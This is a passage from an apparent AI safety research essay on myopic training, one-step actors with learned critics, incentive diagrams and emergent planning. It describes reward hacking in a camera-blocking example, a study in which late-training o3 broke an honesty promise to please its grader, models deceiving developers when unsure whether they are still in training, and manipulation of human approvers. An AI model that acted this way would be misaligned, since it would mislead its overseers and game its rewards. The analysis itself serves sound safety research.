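By the policy improvement theorem, a one-step actor does at least as well as the policy its critic evaluates, but this guarantees little if that policy is very bad. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested the extreme case of a critic that assumes all later actions will be random. They computed exact values for 155 environments from common RL benchmarks, mostly shortened video games and grid worlds. In 104 of them, always choosing the action with the highest value under random play was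 optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 95, and this rule was also optimal in 80 of those.

When random-play values are not good enough, an agent can search every sequence of $k$ actions before it assumes random play. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all their environments needed only a very small $k$. They combine this depth with the difficulty of estimating the values in a single number, the effective horizon:

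$$H = \min_k\,(k + \log_A m_k)$$

Here $A$ is the number of available actions and $m_k$ is the number of random playouts per sequence of $k$ actions that the agent needs for an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The total experience needed for a task of $T$ steps is $T^2A^H$, but in the worst case it grows with $A^T$.

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each, and only one sequence of 20 actions earns a reward. After the correct first action, random play succeeds once in $2^{19}$, or 524,288, attempts. After the wrong one, it never succeeds. An actor that followed the exact values of random play would solve the task, but learning those values would take roughly half a million playouts for the first decision alone. The effective horizon is about as long as the task. If each correct action earned its own reward, random play would quickly show which actions were better, even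 if the agent received all the rewards at the end. A critic can therefore learn from delayed rewards, but it has difficulty when rewards are so rare that they almost never appear in its training data.

The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. PPO solves them with fewer than 1.5 million steps of experience, while the worst-case formula gives more than $10^{25}$ steps. The study covers only deterministic environments, so it doesn't show how often random-play values would suffice in noisier ones.

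### Vehicles and robots

Controllers for vehicles and robots often combine a short plan with a critic. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, tested how much the critic adds for a simulated truck on a three-lane motorway where other vehicles react to it. Each planning step covers 0.4 seconds. The critic learned from millions of steps of simulated driving, and its estimates replaced the usual assumption that nothing after the last planned step matters. The cost in this table combines collisions and unsafe gaps with smaller penalties, such as those for driving at the wrong speed:

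| Steps planned | Collisions without critic | Cost without critic | Collisions with critic | Cost with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 234,519 | 0% | 1,475 |
| 2 | 0% | 1,769 | 0% | 585 |
| 3 | 0% | 830 | 0% | 329 |
| 4 | 0% | 1,259 | 0% | 979 |
| 5 | 0% | 754 | 1% | 1,872 |

Without a critic, the one-step truck kept to its target speed until it hit the vehicle in front. The critic prevented these crashes, but so did a second step of planning. The critic with three steps of planning gave the best result. Costs varied greatly between the 100 test episodes, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The critic also did not save computing time, since one step with it took 29 milliseconds and five steps without it took 17.5.

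Hamze and colleagues also tried letting the truck take the action the critic scored highest, with no planning. The truck had no collisions and an average cost of 551, though it drove more slowly than it did with the planners that had no critic.

For comparison, a simple driving model that simulated 10 further steps replaced the critic. The one-step truck then crashed in 39% of episodes, and extending the simulation to 20 steps raised this to 43%. The simulated driver kept safe gaps that the truck could not keep in real traffic, so the model's forecasts were too optimistic.

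Other control studies support combining a critic with a short plan. In *TACTIC* (2026), a robot arm in a maze succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with its value function and 2 of 10 without it. *Q-Guided Stein Variational Model Predictive Control via RL-informed Policy Prior* (2025) found that planning three steps with a critic worked better than planning one on a reaching task. In *Soft MPCritic* (2026), planning 5 steps instead of 20 slowed learning, but the controller still performed well after more training. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning length of trained agents on four control tasks and got the best results with between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the original setting of 6.

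All these controllers use the critic while they act, but a critic can also be used only in training. *Chunking the Critic* (Tian, Celik and Neumann, 2026) took this approach with simulated robots. Some earlier methods handle long tasks by having the actor choose several actions at once, which speeds up learning but leaves the robot unable to react until it has finished the sequence. Tian and colleagues kept an actor that chooses one action at a time and improved the critic instead. Their critic learns from the actual rewards over the next 1 to 16 steps, plus its own estimate of what follows, and longer windows within this range helped.

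The method succeeded in 96.8% of attempts at a precise box-pushing task that gives rewards throughout, while earlier methods reached at most 85%. When Tian and colleagues also let the actor choose four actions at once, success rose to 99.5%. With a good critic, choosing one action at a time lowered success by about three percentage points on this task.

### Language-model agents

The gains for language-model agents have been smaller so far. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) had one model propose four or eight actions each turn and a stronger model choose which to carry out. The stronger model had no special training as a critic, and its foresight came from computation at the moment of decision. It was instructed to pick the action most likely to make real progress, and it chose before seeing any results, much as an overseer does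 when giving foresight approval.

Bhandari and colleagues tested two proposing models on Terminal-Bench, 89 long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The best settings raised the smaller model's success rate from 47.5% to 55.2% and the larger one's from 73.3% to 77.9%. Agents also needed 40% to 50% fewer turns and were less likely to keep repeating a failed command. But generating and comparing the candidates used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens. With only two candidates per turn, the results were about the same as with no critic.

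The models used as critics can solve more than 80% of these tasks on their own. As critics for the smaller model, they closed less than a quarter of the gap between its score and theirs. A chess program can score every legal move, but these tasks allow far too many possible commands to score them all, so the critic can only choose among the actions the smaller model proposes. The smaller model could already solve nearly half of the tasks alone, so the experiment measures what a critic adds to a fairly capable agent. A truly short-sighted agent might gain more or less.

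Other groups use critics to train language-model agents. *From Outcomes to Steps* found that a standard critic ranked early actions little better than chance, so its own critic also predicts the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task. An action gets credit when this probability rises afterwards, and gets less credit when the prediction seems unreliable. Across five benchmarks, this raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over other RL methods. *FOCUS* (2026) improves its critic by rerunning the agent from the mid-task points whose outcomes should correct the critic most, and it outperforms methods that have no critic. Both studies compare one form of ordinary RL with another, so neither shows how much a critic would help an agent whose training ignored later rewards.

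### When the critic did not rescue the actor

Rare rewards have been a problem in practice as well as in effective-horizon theory. When Tian and colleagues' box-pushing robot received its task rewards only at the end, its success rate fell to 60%, compared with 70% for an earlier method that plans the whole movement in advance. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single actor with critics is not enough for long tasks with safety limits, because it explores too little and errors in its estimates build up. Above the short-sighted actor, they add a far-sighted policy with its own long-term critics, which regularly sets a nearby subgoal for the actor to reach. They report that this works on long navigation and manipulation tasks that earlier safe-RL methods could not solve.

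Unfamiliar situations cause a different kind of failure. Hamrick and colleagues gave some MuZero agents a perfect simulator and had them try every action once, then take the one with the highest estimated value. In Sokoban, this worked much worse than following the policy network without search. The value function had been trained mostly on actions the policy was likely to choose, and its errors were larger for the others. The chess network should be less prone to this failure because its training data included a value for every legal move. In new Pac-Man mazes, agents scored well below agents trained on those mazes, even when they searched with a perfect simulator.

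A critic can still help an agent return to familiar states. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) trained simulated vehicles to imitate an expert driver. Without a value function, many vehicles that started facing the wrong way drove randomly and never returned to the expert's route. Vehicles that planned with the value function alone improved quickly but were very unstable, so the planner also needed the immediate cost of each step.

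Even accurate values may not be enough to finish a task. In winning positions, the chess network often gave several moves almost the same score, close to 100%, so it switched between ways of winning and sometimes let the game end in a draw. The corridor example had the same problem without discounting, since a slow route to the exit was worth as much as a quick one. For their games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all of them looked certain to win, so the network's rating there reflects a small amount of search. The network also receives only the current position and cannot plan to avoid draws by threefold repetition.

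Finally, a critic that learns from an actor's own games can get stuck with bad play. Tesauro warned that a program playing itself may see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works well against itself. Researchers had already found such failures in draughts and Go. TD-Gammon avoided this because the dice forced it into new positions, and Tesauro suggested adding randomness when training programs for games without dice. In MuZero, search provided some of the variety. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that choosing actions by search during training led the agent to states that were more useful to learn from.

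## Does the actor still have a reason to influence the future?

According to the formal test MONA's designers use, a one-step actor has a reason to influence its score and the next state, but nothing later. It can still carry out a long scheme if the critic gives each step the highest score. Training on scores that reflect long-term outcomes might also teach the actor to plan, or to pursue those outcomes for their own sake. There is good evidence that game-playing networks learn to plan, but much less about what they pursue.

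### Incentives as paths in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows what a decision can affect and what the decision-maker's objective depends on. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw decisions, utilities (the quantities the agent tries to maximise) and all other variables as nodes. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. The choice of post affects clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to find posts that suit the user, but not to make the user's opinions more extreme so that the clicks become easier to predict.

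To find out whether the system has an incentive to control opinions, imagine that the user sees the usual post but holds the opinions that a different post would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system can gain or lose by influencing opinions. In general, let $X$ be any variable and $X_d$ the value it would take if the agent made decision $d$. The agent has a control incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

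$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

Here $o$ is what the agent has observed, $U$ is its total utility, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility it would get if decision $d$ affected only $X$.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. If no such path exists, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect any utility. In both cases, replacing $X$ with $X_d$ leaves the utility unchanged, so the two sides of the formula are equal. For any diagram with such a path, they show how to choose numbers that make the two sides differ.

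A missing path therefore rules out an incentive, whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it would be.

### What MONA's theorem proves

Farquhar and colleagues draw one diagram for ordinary RL and one for MONA. In both, the action $a_i$ leads to a state $s_i$, which leads to $s_{i+1}$, and so on to the final state $s_T$. Here $s_i$ is the state just after the action, not the one just before it. The test examines one decision at a time, so the actor's later actions are part of how each state leads to the next.

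In the diagram for ordinary RL, every reward from $r_i$ to $r_T$ is a utility for the decision $a_i$, whereas in the diagram for MONA, only the immediate reward $r_i^I$ and the approval $r_i^A$ are.

Theorem 3.1 says that a MONA agent choosing $a_i$ has a control incentive over $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ but over no later state or reward. An agent trained by ordinary RL has one over every state and reward from step $i$ to the end. To prove the claim about ordinary RL, take any reward $r_j$ from step $i$ onwards and follow the arrows:

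$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

This path ends at a utility, so every state and reward on it passes the test. In MONA, the only paths to a utility are

$$a_i \to s_i \to r_i^I \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_i \to s_i \to r_i^A$$

The action still affects $s_{i+1}$ and everything after it. But the later rewards are not utilities for this decision, and no arrow leads from a later state back to $r_i^I$ or $r_i^A$. So no path through a later state reaches a utility, which completes the proof.

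The last step requires the approver to score the action before seeing what it leads to. If the approver waited, there would be an arrow from $s_{i+1}$ to $r_i^A$, and the actor would again have an incentive to influence later states. A learned critic can meet this condition even if it was fitted to outcomes, because those outcomes come from earlier episodes. The diagram for a one-step actor with such a critic has the same arrows as the diagram for MONA, so the path test gives the same result for both designs.

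The remaining incentives can also cause harm. Farquhar and colleagues note that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate its approver, for example by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. In the camera example, the state just after the first action includes whether the camera is blocked, so the theorem allows a one-step actor to have an incentive to block it. The theorem rules out only an incentive, at that first decision, to bring about the double delivery.

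### Why the actor can still carry out the scheme

In the camera example, a one-step actor completes the hack when the approval equals the optimal values of the flawed reward, because blocking the camera then scores 1.8 and delivering a box scores only 1. However, at the first decision the actor has no control incentive over the second delivery.

Theorem 3.1 is still correct. The second delivery influenced the first decision only through the number 1.8, which the critic had worked out in advance. In the diagram, that number is part of the rule that turns a blocked camera into an approval score. The path test uses only the arrows, so the origin of the rule doesn't affect its result. The theorem therefore describes the actor's objective but doesn't rule out a scheme encoded in the score, as happened here.

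Everitt and colleagues state that control incentives exclude the side effects of an optimal policy. An agent has no control incentive over a variable that no utility depends on, even if every optimal policy pushes that variable the same way. For the one-step actor, the later stages of a scheme are side effects in this sense.

The same gap appears in their remedy for the recommendation system. They suggest rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model instead of real clicks, which removes the path through the user's opinions. But they warn that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without "baking in" the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. If the model learned from users whom earlier posts had already polarised, it could give polarising posts high scores, and the system would show them even without an incentive to change anyone's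 mind. They solve this by training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. A critic for long tasks can't be trained this way, because its purpose is to estimate what an action leads to.

The theorem does help identify what controls the actor's behaviour. Suppose the designers correct the reward so that a double delivery earns nothing extra, but forget to update the critic. Blocking still scores 1.8, so the one-step actor keeps blocking the camera for no gain. If they instead correct the critic and leave the reward alone, the actor stops. An agent that worked out future rewards for itself would respond to the corrected reward and ignore the corrected critic. The designers can therefore stop a one-step actor's scheme by changing the critic's scores, as long as they know which scores to change and the actor follows them.

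The diagram also assumes that the actor's own reward can't depend on choices made at other steps by actors like it. *Open Problems with Myopia* changes its button example to show how this assumption can fail. In the new version, pressing the button gives +1 immediately and −10 to every agent at a step after 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is at, and puts the chance of being past step 1,000 at $p$, expects a reward of $1 - 10p$ from pressing. If $p$ is above 10%, it doesn't press, even though it cares only about its own step. Xu and Hubinger apply this to an AI system that can't tell whether it is still in training. Such a system might deceive its developers because it may already be at the stage where deception benefits it.

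They also point out that any sequence of actions fits some one-step objective. For example, an agent whose goal at each step is "do not press the button" would be perfectly short-sighted but behave just like an agent that plans ahead.

### Is imitating a planner different from planning?

Theorem 3.1 also doesn't cover what a trained actor computes internally. AI safety researchers debated this in 2020, in response to Ngo's argument that one-step training on optimal values rewards the same behaviour as ordinary RL.

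Demski saw no significant difference between Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm that learns optimal action values, and training a one-step actor to imitate a Q-learner. Calling the imitator myopic seemed misleading, since it would behave just as far-sightedly. Demski wanted a definition under which training counts as myopic only if small errors in the score are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome.

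The main case discussed was HCH, an idealised overseer consisting of a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Demski thought a one-step actor could safely imitate a trustworthy HCH if the errors in its answers to different questions were independent. If one wrong conclusion about human values spread through the whole consultation tree, the result could be as bad as an error in a long-term reward.

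Hubinger accepted that the two training setups were the same, but argued that the resulting models could still differ internally. If a Q-learner has an odd habit, a model that imitates it will copy the habit, while a model that optimises the reward directly will not. Hubinger wanted a model that tries to match HCH on each question separately. A model that tried to minimise its total error over many episodes might give simpler answers than HCH would, to make its task easier in later episodes.

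The camera example shows what such an internal difference could look like. Imagine three actors that have all learned to block the camera. The first has memorised the scores. The second works out what will follow from each action, but only to predict how the critic will score it. The third wants the reward for the double delivery. Now suppose each actor learns of one of the corrections described above but receives no further training:

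| Actor | Critic corrected, reward still flawed | Reward corrected, critic still flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Has memorised the scores | Blocks | Blocks |
| Plans in order to predict the score | Delivers | Blocks |
| Plans in order to get the later reward | Blocks | Delivers |

Before either correction, all three choose the same actions and receive the same scores. Training based only on actions and scores therefore can't directly favour one of them, though some may be easier for a network to learn than others. Ngo raised this problem with Hubinger, asking what in myopic training would select a model that tries to match HCH at each step over one that adopts HCH's goal.

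Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and later the senior author of the MONA paper, thought this might be the crux. Shah, Ngo and Demski agreed that myopic cognition would be valuable, but doubted that myopic training was likely to produce it, because an actor may need to plan to predict a far-sighted score. Shah still favoured myopic training because he thought errors in approval do less damage than errors in reward. Hubinger cared more about the cognition than the training, and thought non-myopic training could plausibly produce a myopic thinker.

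### Planning inside game-playing networks

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found planning in an agent with no built-in search or world model, so a one-step actor's lack of both doesn't show that it can't plan. Their agent plays Sokoban on an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets, where one careless push can make a level impossible. Its network, of a type called DRC, performs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

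Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted both far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes often grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

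To check that the agent uses these plans, the researchers edited them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and added signals to the network that marked the short path as unused and the start of the long path as used. The agent then took the long path and solved the level 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% with random signals of similar size. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route, and succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% with random signals.

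Another set of levels tested the agent's foresight. In each, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and the obvious first push would seal off a second box at the far end. The agent solved none of 200 such levels when it had to move immediately. When Bush and colleagues made it wait a few steps first, it solved the vast majority, because its network kept improving the plan while it waited. For some of these levels, inserting the missing part of the plan worked as well as the extra time.

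The agent learned by ordinary RL, so the experiment doesn't show directly that one-step training would also produce planning. But an actor that has to match optimal Sokoban values must distinguish a push that leads to a solution from one that ruins the level, and planning is one way to do that. Bush and colleagues also cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found signs of look-ahead in a network from Leela Chess Zero, which learns its moves by copying the results of a search in each position. This is closer than ordinary RL to training a one-step actor on far-sighted scores, although look-ahead in chess is narrower evidence than the full planning process found in Sokoban.

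In both cases, the actor and critic share most of their network. In AlphaZero and Leela, one set of layers processes the position, and separate outputs at the end suggest moves and estimate the result. DRC agents are usually built this way too. Training that corrects the critic's estimates also changes the shared layers, so whatever the critic learns about distant outcomes becomes available to the actor. The Sokoban edits show that the agent acts on its plans, but not whether the actor's training or the critic's produced them. Sharing a network doesn't affect Theorem 3.1, which concerns only the objective, but it does make it harder to argue that all the foresight stays in the critic. Separate networks have no shared layers through which the actor could gain this foresight. Farquhar and colleagues used them in their coding experiment, with one language model as the policy and another to estimate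 values.

None of this shows what the agent wants, because the second and third actors in the table above would both contain plans that a probe could find and an experimenter could edit. Telling them apart requires changing what the agent believes about its score and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

### When models learn to pursue the score

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs. A model can earn high rewards without being reward-seeking if it has learned good habits and never considers how the grader will score it.

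The method takes two copies of the same model and trains each further on a different set of invented documents. The two sets describe opposite grader preferences, so if the copies then behave differently, beliefs about the grader must be affecting behaviour. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would work less well, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can complete the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

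| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version mostly did what the grader rewarded, and often stated this choice in its written reasoning. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during training, while other parties, such as users and developers, changed little in influence relative to one another.

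The late version of o3 resembles the second actor in the camera example, whose behaviour changes with the scorer's preferences. If one-step actors learned to behave like this, the critic would largely control them. They would carry out a scheme if a flawed critic favoured it, and stop once someone corrected the critic. But the definition of reward-seeking also covers models that please the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. A model of that kind has a reason to influence the future. It would also change its behaviour when it learned that the grader's preferences had changed, so while a grader is present, the test can't distinguish it from a model with no further aim. The study also didn't compare one-step training with ordinary RL, so it doesn't show whether a shorter horizon makes either kind less likely.

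*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines why training produces such traits. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait correlates with reproductive success, and replaces reproductive success with reward. In a toy experiment, the reward depended only on an action's quality, but a second trait was correlated with quality. That trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait couldn't become more or less common if none of the available actions displayed it.

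For a one-step actor, this suggests that the effect of training depends on whether a tendency to pursue later outcomes raises or lowers the next score. If the actor gives up some of its present score to gain more later, the tendency correlates negatively with the score and training weakens it, which is how short-sighted training offers protection. With a far-sighted critic, however, an actor that pursues later outcomes may be better at finding the actions the critic scores highly. The correlation could then be positive, and training would strengthen the tendency even though the actor's objective includes no later reward.

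Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training, similarly argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith thinks this holds whether the episodes are long, or short but designed to induce long-term optimisation. A one-step actor with a far-sighted critic is an extreme example of the short-episode case.

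The variety of training tasks may matter too. In the simple mathematical model in the essay *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it is rare at the start. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common in training. Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely more on reward-seeking as training continues, because tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many different environments, whereas a habit learned in one task may not help in another.

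This argument doesn't depend on the discount factor. If a single critic scores a one-step actor on thousands of different tasks, the actor could also learn to predict what the critic will score highly. It would learn to seek the next score, and a model that sought only the next score would fit the description in Theorem 3.1.

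## Is the critic itself a long-term optimiser?

Training rewards a critic for predicting future reward accurately, whether that reward is high or low. A critic can therefore encode that blocking the camera increases future reward without having any incentive to get the camera blocked. But an actor and a critic that keep learning from each other do optimise long-term reward together, and some methods of selecting critics favour those that influence events over those that only predict them.

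### What the critic's loss rewards

Let $V_w$ be a critic with parameters $w$. After the system moves from state $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, temporal-difference learning adjusts $w$ to reduce the loss

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,r + \gamma V_{\bar w}(s') - V_w(s)\,\big]^2$$

Here $\bar w$ is a copy of the parameters that the calculation treats as constant. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error $\delta$, and a gradient step changes the parameters by

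$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\delta\,\nabla_w V_w(s)$$

This is the earlier temporal-difference update in a form that suits a neural network, with $r + \gamma V_{\bar w}(s')$ as the target. The loss depends only on the size of the error, so a critic that predicts 5 has a loss of 8 whether the target is 1 or 9.

Because the target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, the critic could also reduce its error by changing that estimate. Suppose the critic values the blocked state correctly at 2 but still values the start at 1. When the actor blocks the camera, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$. With the target held fixed, training can only raise the estimate for the start towards 1.8. If the target could change too, training would also lower the correct estimate for the blocked state.

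A critic could also reduce its average error by steering the actor towards situations that are easy to predict. The critic's update doesn't reinforce this either, because it takes the states and rewards in the data as given, regardless of how the critic's estimates influenced them.

A critic with the exact action values, 1 for delivering and 1.8 for blocking, has zero loss whether the actor delivers one box or blocks the camera and delivers both. So its training gives it no incentive to favour either outcome, although any actor that picks the higher-valued action will block the camera.

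### How two short-sighted steps add up

Policy iteration, the cycle of evaluating an actor and then improving it by one step, can build a long scheme. The camera example shows how if we add a step, so that the agent must fetch a cover before it can block the camera. At every stage, the agent can deliver one box for a reward of 1. At the start it can instead fetch the cover, and once it holds the cover it can instead cover the camera, both for no reward. Once the camera is covered, it can also deliver both boxes for a reward of 2. Any delivery ends the episode, and the discount factor is still 0.9. The first actor always delivers one box.

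| Round | Values of the current actor (start, holding cover, camera covered) | New choice at the start | New choice holding the cover | New choice with the camera covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Deliver one | Deliver one | Deliver both |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2 | Deliver one | Cover the camera | Deliver both |
| 3 | 1, 1.8, 2 | Fetch the cover | Cover the camera | Deliver both |

Each round adds one earlier step to the scheme. After the third round, the actor carries out all of it, and a fourth round changes nothing.

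In general, the policy improvement theorem shows that the new actor is never worse than the old one in any state. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and each round either improves the value of some state or leaves all the values unchanged, so the process must stop. When it stops, no single action can improve on the actor's choice in any state. The actor's values then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so the actor is optimal over the long run.

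Neither half of the cycle searches for long-term plans. The evaluation step can estimate the values of any actor, including one that never touches the camera, and the improvement step compares single actions. Foresight builds up over repeated rounds, so the number of rounds matters in much the same way as a planning horizon. If designers freeze the critic after the first round, the actor delivers one box at the start.

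Practical actor-critic methods take many small, incomplete steps of each kind, and their critics usually learn only from situations the system reaches. If the actor never picks up the cover, even by accident, the critic gets no data on the value of covering the camera. So the proof doesn't guarantee that a real system will find the scheme, but it shows which way continued training pushes the system.

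### Two agents or one?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test for which parts of such a system are agents. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

They apply the test to an actor-critic system that makes a single decision. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action it takes. The critic's utility is $-(R-Y)^2$, where $R$ is the actual reward and $Y$ is the estimate. Suppose the environment changes so that a different action earns the reward. If the critic's estimates stayed the same, the actor's best choice would too. But the critic's best estimates do change, because its utility depends on the actual reward, and the actor's choice then changes with them. By this test the system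 contains two agents with different objectives, and neither objective is to obtain reward.

This matters for the path test that MONA's designers use. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned such tests in 2019 because of a plausible diagram of this system that treats only the critic as an agent. In that diagram, the test finds no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although the whole system is plainly trying to influence both. Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is wrong because it omits the actor, and that the path test was made for single agents. They also offer a simpler diagram that merges the actor and critic into one agent, and there the test does find both incentives.

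They didn't prove that merging the parts was legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) does so for the one-decision system. It requires the simple model to stay accurate under interventions. For example, if someone changes how actions affect the state, the detailed model and the simple one must still predict the same behaviour. The paper proves that the merged model meets this requirement and that the merged agent chooses whatever maximises the actual reward. The proof doesn't cover problems with several steps, but policy iteration gives a similar result for those when the critic's values are exact.

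Jørgensen and colleagues use "agent" in a limited sense, for any group whose behaviour can be predicted by treating it as rational and goal-directed. Anything can be described as maximising a constant, so they also ask whether the group's behaviour changes with circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose parts never respond to changes elsewhere cannot be an agent in this stronger sense. Kenton and colleagues similarly treat an RL training process as an agent, but usually not the fixed policy it produces.

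If designers correct the flawed reward while the critic is still learning, its estimates will eventually reflect the correction and the actor will stop blocking the camera. An actor and a frozen critic may together fail the formal test for agency and still carry out a scheme learned in earlier training.

Kenton and colleagues' analysis also limits what MONA's Theorem 3.1 can show about a system with a learned critic. They return to the recommendation system whose designers replaced real clicks with predicted ones. If the prediction model learned from past users, a change in how posts affect people's opinions would change the model, and through it the system's recommendations. The original diagram doesn't show this connection. They conclude that the path test is reliable only if the rules behind everything except the agent's decisions are independent of one another. A critic trained on outcomes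 violates that condition because its scoring rule depends on how the later states behave. The actor still has no direct incentive to influence those states, but the system that trains the actor and critic adapts to them.

### Why acting may need a separate predictor

*The Credit Assignment Problem* suggests that this division may be hard to avoid. Unlike a predictor, which can correct itself from what it observes, a system that learns to act never observes what would have happened if it had acted differently. Demski argues that it therefore needs another source of corrections, which it gets by having one part learn to predict value and another learn to act from those predictions.

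Policy-gradient methods and evolution are partial exceptions. Policy-gradient methods can credit every earlier action with the reward that followed and rely on the errors averaging out. Demski notes that this makes the corrections much noisier and seems to require the system to keep returning to similar situations. Evolution selects behaviour directly by reproductive success, but an individual animal can't learn that way during its lifetime.

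The split works only if the actor's goals don't distort the predictions. Demski recalls the classifier systems that John Holland began developing in the 1970s, in which small rules passed reward back to the rules that had activated them. Useless rules could accumulate reward by activating useful ones. If a critic received credit whenever the system did well, it could likewise be rewarded for false estimates that were useful or flattering. Demski therefore describes the predictive part as a protected layer that must be judged only on accuracy.

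But complete protection is impractical. No system can predict everything, so its goals have to influence what it predicts. When the actor and critic share network layers, training the actor also changes the critic.

Demski also finds it odd that one part of the system maximises utility while the other, the critic, maximises accuracy, and calls them "two different consequentialist agents". Demski speculates that a system that dropped this division to pursue a single goal might lose the structure that let it learn to act. If so, an accurate critic with no aims of its own is a normal part of a goal-directed system, and finding one is weak evidence about whether the whole system is safe.

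### Predictions that change what they predict

The critic influences its own future training data, though so far it has had no incentive to use that influence. Its estimates change the actor, the actor changes which states and rewards occur, and those become the critic's next training data. Research on "performative prediction" covers forecasts that, like these, affect what they predict.

Imagine a forecaster who publishes a probability $p$ that a bank will fail. Nervous depositors read the forecast, so the true probability becomes $f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$. The expected squared error is

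$$(p - f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1 - f(p))$$

The first term measures inaccuracy and the second measures how uncertain the outcome is.

| Published forecast | Resulting probability of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Only 0.5 is a fixed point, a forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it. It also has the highest expected error of any forecast, because it leaves the outcome most uncertain. A forecaster who accounted for the reaction and cared only about the error would publish 0 or 1.

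Treutlein and Hudson, in *Proper scoring rules don’t guarantee predicting fixed points*, study this problem for an AI system that answers questions. A strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error, guarantees that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true beliefs, but only if the forecast can't change the outcome. Their follow-up, *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, considers training that ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. In the bank example, such training treats $f(p)$ as a constant, so it always moves $p$ towards $f(p)$ and settles at 0.5. The temporal-difference update similarly ignores the critic's effect on the data it is trained on.

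A fixed point can be harmful even when the predictions there are accurate. Suppose someone often asks a predictor what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular, which makes the predictions more accurate, and both may settle into a pattern that nobody chose. A critic can get stuck in a similar way. If it underrates an action, the actor stops trying it, and the critic gets no data to correct the mistake. Both can happen without the predictor or the critic preferring any particular outcome.

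### When selection exposes the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests when learners start to exploit their influence over their own data. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent, even with plenty of capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the reward and loss stay the same.

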